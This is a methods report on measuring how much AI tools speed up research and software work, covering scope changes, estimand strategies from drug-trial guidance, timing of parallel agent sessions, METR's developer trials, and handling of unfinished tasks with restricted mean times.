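Scope changes can affect the measured speedup even when AI doesn't cause them. Suppose the refusal study takes 48 hours without AI and 30 with it, and half the researchers in each arm do 12 hours of extra work. The averages become 54 and 36 hours, and the speedup falls from 1.6 to 1.5.

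### Scope in METR's 2025 trial

The short issue descriptions in METR's 2025 trial left developers some choice about how much to build, so Becker and colleagues looked for signs that AI had expanded the scope of the issues. To account for differences in issue size, they divided the lines of code written for each issue by the hours the developer had forecast it would take without AI. Developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour when they could use AI.

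The p-value was 0.16, so if AI had no effect on the amount of code, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. The measure is also noisy because the experimenters couldn't separate the lines developers wrote from those in program-generated files. And AI may write longer code for the same job.

Whether AI helped depends on how one interprets the 47% increase in code. If all the extra code was extra work, developers with AI did 1.47 / 1.19, or about 1.24, times as much work per hour, so AI sped them up. If the extra code was only wordiness, the speedup stays at 0.84, which is a slowdown. The true speedup could be anywhere between the two, and the trial's data can't narrow the range much.

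After the study, Becker and colleagues also asked developers whether the scope of their issues had tended to grow when AI was allowed. Those who said yes were slowed down less than those who said no. Becker and colleagues count this as evidence against scope growth as the cause of the slowdown, since it would be expected to slow the first group more. They add that the self-reports may be unreliable and that the trial was too small to support firm conclusions about subgroups.

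A bigger trial would still face another problem, because the developers who get the most out of AI may be the ones with time to spare for extra work. Suppose two developers each have a 60-minute issue. One finishes it in 45 minutes with AI, then spends 20 minutes on extra tests, taking 65 in total. The other struggles with the tool, takes 75 minutes and adds nothing. The first developer was slowed by 8% and the second by 25%, but only the first was slowed because the issue grew. Comparing developers who report growth with those who don't therefore can't show how growth affected either group.

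The developers' comments differ on whether AI changed the scope of their work. One said the scope of a change didn't vary because he knew how it should be made. Another said he wouldn't have put so much effort into the Python tooling without AI, and a third made tedious changes that he would otherwise have questioned. Becker and colleagues list scope growth among the factors whose effect on the slowdown is unclear, which seems right.

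Abandonment was easier to examine because developers gave reasons for it. They deliberately dropped 24 issues, 11 of them because the work turned out to be too hard, five because it no longer mattered and three because someone else had done it. The developers said the ban on AI wasn't the reason, and Becker and colleagues found no sign that it was when they reviewed the issues by hand.

### Reports from 2025 and 2026

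Evidence from newer tools points more consistently towards changes in scope, but most of it is self-reported. Code quality, tests and documentation differed between the arms of METR's second trial, and some developers told METR (2026) that once they had AI agents, they attempted different types of task that suited the agents' strengths.

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, a post by an interpretability researcher, describes how this might happen in safety research. The researcher's team works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into parts that people can study separately. The team spent most of its time on a loop of training small "toy" models with many combinations of settings, looking at the results and adjusting the training method. With more than 20 possible adjustments, no team can try every combination. The researcher proposes giving many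 AI agents a few rounds of the loop each, so that the team only reviews a shortlist of results and ideas. With better tooling, the researcher expected this to make the work three to five times faster.

That number is a forecast, which the author cut to 1.5 to 2 times two months later. The project had moved from toy models to real ones, so a training run that used to take less than an hour took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The reason for the cut is more useful to a trial designer than either number. People run more side experiments when each one is quick and has a clear result, so the refusal study is likely to grow if the supplied model is small. The fine-tuning experiment has less room to grow, because each extra idea needs hours of training and both arms have the same computing allowance.

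Other researchers describe the same pull towards larger projects. Kinsella, in *Five Thoughts on Agentic Research*, writes about using agents on a project with 1.4 million parliamentary transcripts and concludes that the real change is in scope. The agents can take up hours of a researcher's time instead of saving it. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), on AI tools for improving the performance of computer systems, observes that people often stop after a breakthrough while the tools keep testing variations.

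AI can also change the mix of work within a project. METR (2026) models this for staff at Anthropic, whose code output had risen eightfold on average. In the model, AI makes coding g times faster and doesn't affect other work. The researcher's overall uplift is

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where β is the share of time spent on coding before AI and σ measures how easily extra code can replace other work. Code output rises by a factor of

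M = g^σ / U^(σ−1).

If β = 0.25 and σ = 2, which are illustrative values and not METR's, an eightfold rise in code output would mean that coding is about 3.6 times as fast but the researcher's overall uplift is only about 1.7. Code output rises by more than coding speed because the researcher now spends 55% of the working day coding instead of 25%. In a trial, this would show up as a change of method, with more experiments and less reading or thinking.

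The most striking testimony is about changes in the research question. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says that he can now find out whether a question is worth pursuing using only Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a few days of computing. He used to need other people's time. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that researchers with agents can pursue more ideas and abandon dead ends sooner, but doesn't measure either effect.

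*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey that asked Microsoft developers whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. Of 331 answers, 45% described familiar work done faster, 36.9% described work that had been out of reach or impractical, and 12.4% described new work such as directing AI agents. Fewer than one in ten of the invited developers replied, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The question also encouraged answers about new abilities, so it is notable that the most common answer was about speed.

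A larger project isn't necessarily better. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites an experiment by Martin-Lopez and colleagues with 69 students, researchers and professional developers. AI assistance more than doubled the median completeness of their tasks, but their median score on technical questions about the code fell from 100% to 87.5%. A researcher who hands in refusal results for three models may understand the first model less well than one who studied only that model.

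This is enough to justify planning for changes in scope, though it doesn't show how often they happen in randomized trials of research, or how much more often with AI.

### Estimands and events after randomization

Drug trials have a similar problem. Patients stop taking the drug, start another one or die, and the drug may make each of these more or less likely. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, addressed this in E9(R1), an addendum to its statistical guideline. The US Food and Drug Administration published the addendum as non-binding guidance in *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021).

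Under the addendum, designers should define an estimand, the exact quantity the trial is meant to estimate. A full definition specifies the treatments, the population, the variable measured for each person and the summary that compares the groups. It also covers intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and affect what the measurements mean or whether they exist.

Training slides from ICH (2021) show why this is necessary. A trial of a diabetes drug measures blood sugar at week 24, but some patients have needed extra medication by then. "The difference the drug makes at week 24" could mean three things:

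- the difference whether or not patients took extra medication
- the difference if extra medication hadn't been available
- the difference among patients who don't need extra medication

Each question is reasonable, and their answers can differ within the same trial. "The speedup from AI on the refusal study" is ambiguous in the same way once some of the studies have grown in scope.

Under the guideline, a patient who leaves the trial hasn't necessarily had an intercurrent event, but their missing data are a problem for the analysis. Similarly, in a research trial, a participant who stops replying to emails leaves missing data, while one who is still working, but on something else, has had an intercurrent event.

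### Five ways to count a study that grew

Suppose a researcher in the AI arm meets every finish condition for the refusal study after 30 hours, then spends 12 more hours on two further models and hands in all three analyses at hour 42. The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and each leads to a different question about this study.

| Strategy | Question about the refusal study | Data needed |
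|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How does access to AI change the time until researchers hand in whatever the project has become? | Total hours for every study, here 42 |
| Hypothetical | How much faster is the one-model study with AI if researchers stop when it is done? | The hour at which the one-model study met its conditions, here 30 |
| Composite | How many models can researchers trace to an acceptable standard in a fixed 48 hours? | A verdict on each model's analysis, and the same time limit for everyone |
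| While on treatment | How quickly do researchers make progress before the study grows? | Dated milestones or saved copies, and the hour at which the growth began |
| Principal stratum | How much does AI speed up studies that would stay at one model in either arm? | Facts known before randomization that predict which studies will grow |

**Treatment policy** uses the final measurement regardless of the event. It needs few assumptions and keeps every study in its randomly assigned arm. However, it counts the time spent on the two extra models as slowness. It also can't be used when the event leaves nothing to measure. The guideline gives death as an example, and an abandoned study similarly has no finishing time.

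**Hypothetical** strategies estimate what the measurement would have been if the event hadn't happened. According to the guideline, the designer must describe the imagined situation precisely. "If the study hadn't grown" could mean that the researcher stops at hour 30, or that the experimenters banned work on other models, in which case the researcher might have spent the 12 hours polishing the first model. The first interpretation is closer to what a trial of speed is meant to measure.

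If the researcher finished one model before starting the others, the experimenters can read the 30 hours directly from the record. If the researcher worked on all three together and the first met its conditions only at hour 38, someone has to estimate how many of those hours went to the first model. Even a good estimate can't remove the effect of what the researcher learned about that model from working on the second.

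**Composite** strategies make the event part of the outcome. In a drug trial, a patient who stops treatment because of side effects may count as a treatment failure. It would make no sense to count a study as a failure because it grew, so the version in the table counts extra models as an achievement. That turns the trial into a fixed-time design, and the designer has to decide whether a second model should count as much as the first when the researcher can reuse the code. The strategy works better when the researcher replaces the question, since the study can then count as "core scope not finished".

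**While on treatment** uses only what happened before the event, as when a trial measures how well a drug relieved symptoms while terminally ill patients were alive. In the example, growth began as soon as the core scope was finished, so this strategy also gives 30 hours. If growth had begun at hour 20, the analysis would cover only partial progress. Under the guideline, this strategy needs particular care when the event is more common in one group. If studies grow mostly in the AI arm, that arm's record would stop during the quick early stages, while the other arm's record would include the slow finish.

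**Principal stratum** strategies restrict the population to cases that would, or wouldn't, have the event under a given treatment. The guideline distinguishes this from comparing the cases that actually had no event, which can be badly wrong. Suppose each arm has ten studies, five easy and five hard. Easy studies take 40 hours without AI and 20 with it, and hard ones take 60 and 50. With AI, researchers on the easy studies have time left over and add more models, while those on the hard studies don't. Without AI, no study grows. The studies that didn't grow then average 50 hours in both arms, even though AI speeds up the original work in every study.

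The studies that stayed small are then the five hard ones in the AI arm and all ten in the other arm. Both groups average 50 hours, so the comparison gives a speedup of 1.0, although AI shortened every study. The hard studies are the only ones that wouldn't grow in either arm, and their speedup is 60 / 50 = 1.2. We can calculate this here because we know each study's difficulty beforehand. In a real trial, nobody can observe whether an unassisted study would have grown with AI. A designer could ask researchers before the coin flip what they would add if the work went quickly, but their answers would be rough at best.

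The guideline allows a different strategy for each kind of event, and recommends starting from the question of interest instead of from the data that happen to be available. For a trial that measures speed, the following combination avoids heavy assumptions:

- **More work on the same question:** use the hours until the core scope is finished, and report the total hours as well.
- **A different method:** ignore the change, as in treatment policy, as long as the result meets the finish conditions.
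- **A different question:** count the core scope as unfinished, and judge the new work separately.
- **Early abandonment:** count the task as finished if the reason was on the designer's list, and as unfinished otherwise.

Another advantage of counting only the hours needed to finish the core scope is that growth that begins afterwards can't affect the measurement, so only earlier growth needs a judgement.

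### The core-scope checkpoint and the change log

To use these rules, the experimenters need to know when the core scope was finished and what changed along the way. A workable procedure has four parts:

1. When participants believe they have met the core conditions, they save a copy and submit it. This is the checkpoint. If the judges accept the copy, its time is the finishing time. If they don't, the clock resumes.
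2. Participants log every departure from the task statement, with the hour, what changed and why.
3. A blinded judge reads the statement and the log, and sorts each entry into one of the four kinds or "no real change".
4. Participants may carry on after the checkpoint for as long as the trial allows, and record the extra hours separately.

For the refusal study that grew to three models, the log might look like this:

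| Hour | What changed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Searches for components in groups instead of one at a time | The planned search would take three days |
| 30 | Submits the core scope | |
| 31 | Repeats the analysis on a second model | The code needed only one edit |
| 37 | Adds a third model and compares all three | The second model gave a different answer |

The judge would probably call the entry at hour 9 a different method and the one at hour 31 more work on the same question. The entry at hour 37 is harder to classify, because asking why two models differ is arguably a new question. Its classification doesn't affect the finishing time, since the core scope was already done, but it would have mattered if the entry had come at hour 20. A second judge should classify such entries independently, with a third to break ties.

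The reasons researchers change or abandon a task are worth recording. The FDA guidance says that if a trial's analysis treats events differently depending on their reason, size or timing, the trial must record these accurately. The hours alone don't show whether a researcher abandoned a fine-tuning experiment for a reason the trial's designer listed or out of boredom.

A judge should sort the work into the original task and later additions, because participants may sincerely believe that their additions were always part of the task. Staff need to edit the log first so that it doesn't reveal the trial arm, for example by changing "Claude had already adapted the code" to "the code needed only one edit." The judge should finish sorting before anyone calculates the results.

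Participants should do the core scope first where they can. Some will still start a second model early, especially if an agent can run it in the background, and they should record that time as extra. Because it is easy to record too much time as extra, the trial should report the hours to the checkpoint both with and without the extra time. If the two figures lead to different conclusions, the trial is inconclusive.

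Participants paid by the hour have a reason to let a project grow, and AI gives them more ways to do it. A trial designer can pay for extra hours up to the same limit in both arms, or leave them unpaid and accept that fewer people will continue.

The final report should show how many scope changes of each kind occurred in each arm, and when. According to ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted*, the addendum has an equivalent requirement for drug trials and also requires a formal protocol amendment if the estimand changes.

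### Whether logging changes behaviour

Having to log a reason for each departure from the plan may make people depart less often. AI probably creates more temptations to expand a project, so the log could hold back the AI arm more than the other arm. This is a more serious concern than the time the entries take. If each entry takes two minutes and participants make 15 with AI and five without, logging takes 20 minutes longer with AI, about 1% of a 30-hour study, which is small enough to ignore.

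Being in a trial can change behaviour even without a log, and a log adds to that influence. Several developers in METR's 2025 trial told Becker and colleagues that taking part had sometimes led them to overuse AI, although it was unclear whether this affected the slowdown.

To reduce the effect, a trial can have everyone fill in the same short form at the end of each working session, with "no change" as one of the answers. Participants then can't avoid the form by sticking to the plan, but they do have to remember the day's changes. A designer could also run a pilot that randomly assigns half the participants to the full form and the other half to only the checkpoint, then compare how often projects grew in each group. A pilot would detect only a large effect, but smaller effects are less of a concern.

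Logs also have gaps. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI*, some records of what teams did with AI output were missing, perhaps because of both private decisions and the limits of the logging. An empty log therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. Experimenters can compare the log with saved copies of the work, which exist in both arms. They should be wary of relying on transcripts of conversations with an AI assistant, because only the AI arm has them, and they would reveal many more changes there for that reason alone.

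### When changing the question is the right decision

A more basic objection is that the best research often comes from changing the question, and in a trial built around a core scope, this counts as a departure. Choudhuri and colleagues argue this by analogy with the electrification of factories. Factories at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same, and productivity barely moved for decades. It rose once people redesigned the work around what electricity could do. A trial that times the old tasks might likewise measure only the effect of adding AI to unchanged work, and miss the gains from redesigning it.

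*Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* adds that easier implementation could let scientists test speculative ideas they would otherwise have dropped, without making projects shorter. Scientists would explore more ideas, but there would also be more work to review. A trial that only timed a predefined task would not measure this benefit.

A speedup doesn't capture all of AI's effects. METR distinguishes AI's uplift on old tasks, its uplift on new tasks and its uplift in value, and shows that these can differ substantially when people switch to different tasks. A trial with a core scope measures uplift on old tasks. It can also collect some evidence on the other two if participants continue past the checkpoint and blinded judges assess the extra work, but one trial is unlikely to measure all three well.

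Participants who discover early that their question is a bad one need a way to change it. The designer can let them do this by writing half a page on what they found and what they want to do instead. An expert who doesn't know which arm the participant is in then judges whether the new question is better. The participant can switch whatever the expert concludes, but the expert's opinion is recorded.

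Scope changes are hardest to handle when one arm switches questions far more often than the other. Suppose six of 12 researchers with AI change their question, but only one of 12 without it does. Excluding those seven studies would leave two differently selected groups, as in the example of the easy and hard studies. Counting them as unfinished would keep the groups intact but make AI appear to lower the completion rate, even if all six new questions were improvements. Here, the difference in how often people switched is a more important result than the speedup, and its meaning depends on what the experts thought of the new questions. A trial designer who expects such a difference should give everyone a fixed amount of time and have judges grade whatever they produce.

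## Timing the work and counting tasks that never finish

Once the judges accept a checkpoint, the experimenters still have to work out how long it took to produce. For a two-hour bug fix, that is roughly the time the developer spent at the keyboard. A refusal study can last two weeks, some of its experiments run overnight, and the researcher may have other tasks in progress. The experimenters have to decide beforehand which hours count and how to treat tasks that never finish.

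### What the clock should record

These are invented figures for one refusal study, done once without AI and once with it:

| What the trial counts | Without AI | With AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active hours until the first submission | 44 | 26 | 1.7 |
| Active hours until the judges accept the work | 48 | 30 | 1.6 |
| The same, plus repairs over the following month | 50 | 38 | 1.3 |
| Working days from start to acceptance | 10 | 8 | 1.25 |
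| Computer run time, in hours | 20 | 60 | 0.33 |

Active hours, the second row, are the best primary measure for a trial of researchers' speed. These are the hours in which the researcher is paying attention to the task, including writing prompts and reading the output. In METR's 2025 trial, the instructions also counted time spent understanding the issue and checking the work. Checking has to be counted because AI tends to replace writing with checking. Judges' hours belong in a separate total.

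Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for the result, but it can hide time the researcher saves. If the fine-tuning experiment needs ten three-hour training runs on one machine, the runs take 30 hours however quickly the researcher works. Run time is mostly a computing cost, so the trial should log it in both arms and report it beside the speedup.

Rework is the hardest to measure, because people find defects only in work they use. If a colleague builds on one submission and nobody opens another, any defects in the second will go unnoticed. The experimenters could have an outside researcher do the same small follow-up job with every submission, such as running the refusal code on a new set of prompts, and log the hours spent on repairs within 30 days of acceptance.

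### Agents running in parallel

Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of developers working with AI in early 2025 and found that they spent only about 4% of their time waiting for output. Agents now run for much longer, and people fill the time with other work. For *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 developers recruited for their experience of running several AI sessions at once. Eight usually had three sessions going, and the interviewees typically started another because they were idle while an agent worked.

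Some developers in METR's second trial said that working on other things while an agent ran made it hard to report their hours. A researcher might spend 10 minutes telling an agent which components to remove, work on an evaluation build for the two hours the agent needs, then read the results for 20 minutes. The experiment would take 30 minutes of attention and 150 minutes from start to finish. If it takes three hours by hand, the speedup is 6 by the first count and 1.2 by the second. Two honest participants could easily choose different counts. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) names concurrent work as a complication for any measure based on time per task.

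Parallel work also lets the arms interfere with each other when a trial randomizes tasks. During the two-hour wait, the researcher may work on a task assigned to the arm without AI. The agent's interruptions then break up that work, and some of the time lost to using AI is counted in the other arm's hours.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) avoids double counting by dividing the day into 10-minute windows. A window counts once if the person typed at least one message to an agent, however many sessions were open. The method records no work when someone reads output for half an hour without typing, and it can't time people who work without AI. A trial could instead give everyone a timer with one button per task that allows only one task to run at a time, so the hours add up to the length of the working day.

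In the transcript analysis, METR examined 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff in January 2026 and estimated that their tasks would have taken about 1.5 to 13 times as long without AI, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound. A language model estimated the time without AI, and METR could check its estimates against only 34 human ones. People also use Claude Code mostly where they expect it to help. The person with the largest time saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR concludes that trials in which people do one issue at a time may understate what AI can do, and suggests letting participants work on several issues at once or giving them larger ones.

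One way to do this is to time a batch of tasks. Long and colleagues gave 16 developers matched sets of six small coding jobs, one set with their usual tools and one with a dashboard for supervising agents. Both conditions allowed AI, so the trial measured the dashboard's effect. Eight people finished all six jobs without the dashboard and 14 finished with it. The result depends on the measure:

- Average time on the set fell from 16.3 to 13.8 minutes, a speedup of 1.2. This ignores how many jobs people had left undone.
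- Among people who finished both sets, it fell from 15.9 to 12.4 minutes, a speedup of 1.3. At most eight people did so.
- Jobs completed per minute rose by 63%. This gives credit for partly finished sets but treats every job as the same size.

Batches suit short tasks. A batch of three refusal studies would take one person over a month, and few trials could collect enough batches that long.

### METR's follow-up trial

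METR published the results of its second trial in February 2026. Ten of the 57 developers had been in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories.

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
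| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both intervals from the second trial are consistent with no effect. Taken at face value, the results mean that returning developers went from a slowdown to a probable gain within a year, while new ones gained almost nothing, but METR calls the data an unreliable signal and only very weak evidence of how much the effect has grown. Its conversations with developers did lead it to believe that AI was helping them more by early 2026.

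The main reason is selection. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined withheld tasks. One developer said he avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can account for most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take five hours by hand and four with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a speedup of 2.2. If the developer submits only the first eight, the totals fall to 40 and 32 hours, and the speedup is 1.25.

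Lower pay may have made this worse. METR cut the rate from $150 an hour to $50, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI. METR thinks higher expectations of AI mattered more, but it can't separate the two effects using the trial data.

Selection continued after randomization. The developer who finished no task without AI has finished tasks in only one arm, so they can't be used to measure how AI changed that person's work. Unfinished tasks were less of a concern in the first trial, where developers failed to complete seven issues without AI and six with it. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished every issue and 42% among those who finished every issue assigned to be done without AI, so these subgroup figures are noisy.

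Selection probably makes the estimates too low, but errors in reported hours could bias them in either direction, depending on whether developers counted time spent waiting for agents.

TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate how much selection might matter. In the data METR released, AI cut task time by about 6% overall, by 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten by at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. The largest estimate for any one developer was 25%. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that their time savings would have been near the top of the observed range, which gave a cut of about 20%.

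TFD presents this as a rough exercise that deliberately leans towards large effects, and says that no calculation can truly correct for missing data. The 20% figure is not an upper limit, since a task that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI has its time cut by 90%, far more than anything the trial observed. A designer could ask participants to list every task they plan to do in the period, with forecasts, and mark the ones they won't submit. The forecasts would be biased, but they would show whether the missing tasks differ from the rest.

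### The designs METR proposes instead

METR lists six other ways to study the question. They suit research to different degrees:

| Design | What it would help with | Difficulty for research tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay | Refusals to join and withheld tasks | A few days is too short for a refusal study |
| Observational data, such as code records and AI transcripts | Needs nobody to give up AI | People choose when to use AI, and much research leaves no such record |
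| Questionnaires combined with time-use studies | Cheap, and covers work outside the trial | People misjudge their own speed |
| Fixed tasks that the experimenters set | Participants can't withhold tasks | The work isn't the participant's own, so they know less about it |
| Tests of AI agents working alone | Needs no human participants | Doesn't measure how much a person gains |
| Randomizing developers instead of tasks | Choosing tasks to suit the arm | More people refuse to join, and the trial detects less |

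METR notes in its 2026 survey report that surveys have tended to show larger productivity gains than field experiments. For research, fixed tasks with good pay look like the best of the six. The three example tasks in this report already have that form, because the experimenters can supply the model, the behaviour and the statement of the question. Fixed tasks don't bring back people who refuse to work without AI, so the trial should also report how many people declined and why.

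### Counting unfinished tasks

Suppose each arm has ten tasks and a time cap, the longest anyone may work on a task, of 20 active hours.

| Arm | Hours on each finished task | Average | Unfinished at 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5, 7, 10, 12, 15, 17 | 11 | 4 |
| With AI | 5, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 19 | 12 | 1 |

The average time for finished tasks is higher in the AI arm only because that arm includes three long tasks of a kind that nobody finished without AI. The six quickest tasks with AI took 9.2 hours on average, and each was at least as quick as its counterpart in the other arm. An analysis of finished tasks alone still gives a speedup of 11 / 12, or about 0.92, which makes AI appear to slow people down.

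Statisticians call the unfinished tasks censored. The experimenters don't know how long such a task would have taken, but they know it would have taken more than 20 hours, and dropping it throws that knowledge away. The simplest way to keep it is to count each unfinished task as 20 hours:

- Without AI: (6 × 11 + 4 × 20) / 10 = 14.6 hours
- With AI: (9 × 12 + 1 × 20) / 10 = 12.8 hours

The speedup is now 14.6 / 12.8, or 1.14. With only ten tasks in each arm, the interval around the 1.8-hour difference extends about five hours either side. The example shows how the direction of the estimated effect can reverse, but it couldn't establish that AI helps.

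The two averages are restricted means. In *Restricted mean survival time*, Royston and Parmar (2013) define this measure for medical trials as the average of min(T, t*), where T is the time until the event and t* is a cut-off. In a research trial, T is the time to finish the task and t* is the cap. The restricted mean equals the area, from zero to the cap, under a curve showing the share of tasks still unfinished at each hour.

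The measured speedup depends on the cap. With a cap of 10 hours, the averages in the example would be 9.2 hours without AI and 8.9 with it, a speedup of only 1.03. Suppose instead that the cap is 40 hours, and that the four unfinished tasks without AI would have taken 25, 30, 35 and more than 40 hours, and the one unfinished task with AI 30. The averages become 19.6 and 13.8 hours, a speedup of 1.4. A low cap pulls the speedup towards 1 because it cuts off the long tasks, where the arms differ most in this example.

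Yin, Zhang and Jin (2020), in *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials*, found a similar dependence on the cut-off in a trial of the drug combination lopinavir-ritonavir. As in a productivity trial, the event was a good one, clinical improvement, so sooner was better. Up to day 14, patients on the drugs improved 0.67 days sooner on average, and the interval excluded zero. Up to day 28, the difference was larger, at 1.67 days, but its interval included zero. Anyone free to choose the cut-off after the trial could have reported either result. Royston and Parmar insist that the chosen cut-off be explicit, though analysts can explore others. Researchers running a research trial should pilot its cap and state it in the protocol.

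Medical trials more often report a hazard ratio, which here would compare the rates at which unfinished tasks get finished in the two arms. Royston and Parmar argue that a single hazard ratio misleads when the ratio changes over time, as it probably would in research if AI gives people a quick start and then helps less. The restricted mean doesn't need the ratio to stay constant.

Some tasks stop before the cap for reasons unrelated to the work. For example, one of the four unfinished tasks without AI might have ended at hour 8 because the participant fell ill. Counting it as 8 hours would treat illness as a fast finish. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* uses for patients whom researchers lose track of, keeps the task in the calculation until hour 8 and then removes it. Each time a task finishes, the method multiplies the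 unfinished share by the proportion of the remaining tasks that did not finish at that point. Seven tasks remain after hour 8, so the finish at hour 10 cuts the share from 0.8 to 0.8 × 6/7, or 0.69. The restricted mean is 14.2 hours.

This works only if the lost task would have gone much like the others. That is a reasonable assumption when someone falls ill, but not when someone quits because the task is going badly.

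### Abandoned tasks

A participant who quits at hour 8 out of frustration will never finish, so their time to finish, T, is effectively infinite and min(T, 20) is 20. The analysis should count the full 20 hours rather than the 8 worked, because otherwise giving up would make an arm look faster.

Stopping for a reason the designer listed beforehand, such as a model that refuses too few requests to study, is a different case. Suppose the AI arm's one unfinished task had ended this way at hour 6. Counting it as unfinished leaves the AI average at 12.8 hours and the speedup at 1.14. Counting it as finished at hour 6 gives an average of 11.4 hours and a speedup of 1.28. Changing how one task in 20 is counted therefore doubles the apparent gain, from 14% to 28%.

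The first figure measures how quickly researchers produce the deliverable. The second measures how quickly they settle a question, including by finding that it can't be answered as posed. The primary analysis should use the second, since justified stops count as finished, but trial reports should give both figures and the number of justified stops in each arm. A tool that makes people stop early for acceptable reasons may have a quite different effect from one that helps them produce the deliverable.

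Medical trials have had trouble with the same distinction. The investigators in the lopinavir-ritonavir trial treated patients who had died as censored at day 28, just like patients who were still ill. Yin and colleagues object that this can't distinguish a group whose patients died early from one whose patients died late. They treat death as an event that rules out later improvement, and estimate separately how many patients would never improve. They estimate 21% with the drugs and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. A research trial can more simply report how many tasks in each arm ended in an accepted deliverable, a justified stop, an unjustified stop or the cap.

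METR's transcript analysis handled abandoned work in yet another way. When a person dropped one request and switched to another, METR left the first request out of the estimated time without AI but counted the hours spent on it in the time with AI. This is cautious because it assumes that someone working without AI would never have gone down the wrong path.

### Log-time regression and missing review time

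Becker and colleagues' regression of log time adjusts for how long participants expected each task to take, which the restricted means above don't do. It was a good choice for software issues that took about two hours and that developers mostly finished. It could mislead in three ways on longer research tasks.

Unfinished tasks have no completion time, so a regression on log time leaves them out. Without forecasts, the regression on the example's finished tasks shows AI making tasks about 8% longer, the same reversal as before. Adding the forecasts would help if participants had predicted that the three long tasks would be long. But the correlation between forecast and actual time was only about 0.6 for developers who had worked on the same code for years, and a researcher planning a two-week investigation will probably forecast less accurately.

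The regression also measures a typical ratio, which can differ from the ratio of average hours. Suppose the median task takes 40 hours in both arms, but AI makes the times more variable because some projects go very fast and others follow an agent's mistake for a week. If the standard deviation of log time is 0.5 without AI and 1.0 with it, and the logs follow a bell curve, the average task takes 45 hours without AI and 66 with it. The regression would show no effect, although a manager would pay for 45% more hours. This problem doesn't arise if the variation left over after the adjustment doesn't depend on AI, a condition Becker and colleagues state. A designer can check it by comparing that variation between the two arms.

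A third problem is specific to long tasks. If few researchers can do more than one or two of them, the regression has very little data for estimating the effect of the forecasts. It may be better to use a pilot to fix the adjustment in advance.

If every task either finished or reached the cap, a designer can get most of the benefits of both methods by regressing each task's capped hours on its trial arm and forecast. Alternatively, a model that allows observations such as "more than 20 hours" estimates the full speedup instead of the speedup up to the cap, but the result depends on an assumption about how long the unfinished tasks would have taken.

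Filling in missing review times with the arm's average did little harm in the 2025 trial, where corrections took minutes. In research, revision can take days, and the submissions still awaiting review when the trial closes tend to be those that came in late, often because the tasks were harder.

Suppose ten tasks with AI take an average of 30 hours to reach submission. Six get a verdict and need 10 hours of revision each, so the analyst fills in 10 hours for the other four and reports an average of 40 hours. If those four would really have needed 25 hours each, the true average is 46. If the average without AI is 60 hours, the speedup is 1.3 rather than 1.5. The best remedy is to stop assigning new tasks early enough for the judges to review every submission before the trial ends. Where a verdict is still missing, the analyst can treat the task as censored at the hour of submission, then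 repeat the extreme-case check from the 2025 trial, using the longest observed revision time instead of an hour.

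## Calculating speedup when the task has grown

A trial can produce several different speedups when researchers with AI hand in more than the task statement asked for, even if the experimenters have timed every task exactly and the judges have ruled on every submission. In May 2026, METR described the same problem for a person's whole working day, and its framework applies to a single study with a few changes.

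### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who get an AI tool tend to spend their time differently, because the tool makes some tasks much quicker and others hardly at all. METR therefore distinguishes three measures of what it calls uplift:

- Uplift on old tasks takes the tasks people did before AI, and divides the time they need without it by the time they need with it.
- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the tasks people choose once they have AI.
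- Uplift in value divides the value of what people produce with AI by the value of what they produced before, when they are free to change their mix of tasks.

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. The engineer still divides the day equally, and so still writes four documents a day but now writes eight pull requests instead of four. METR supposes that the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests).

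In another example, a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. The day's output rises from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request to four documents and four pull requests.

| Time per pull request | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, then ½ hour | 8 / 6 = 1.33 (+33%) | √32 / √16 = 1.41 (+41%) | 12 / 8 = 1.50 (+50%) |
| 5 hours, then 1 hour | 8 / 4.8 = 1.67 (+67%) | √16 / √3.2 = 2.24 (+124%) | 24 / 8 = 3.00 (+200%) |

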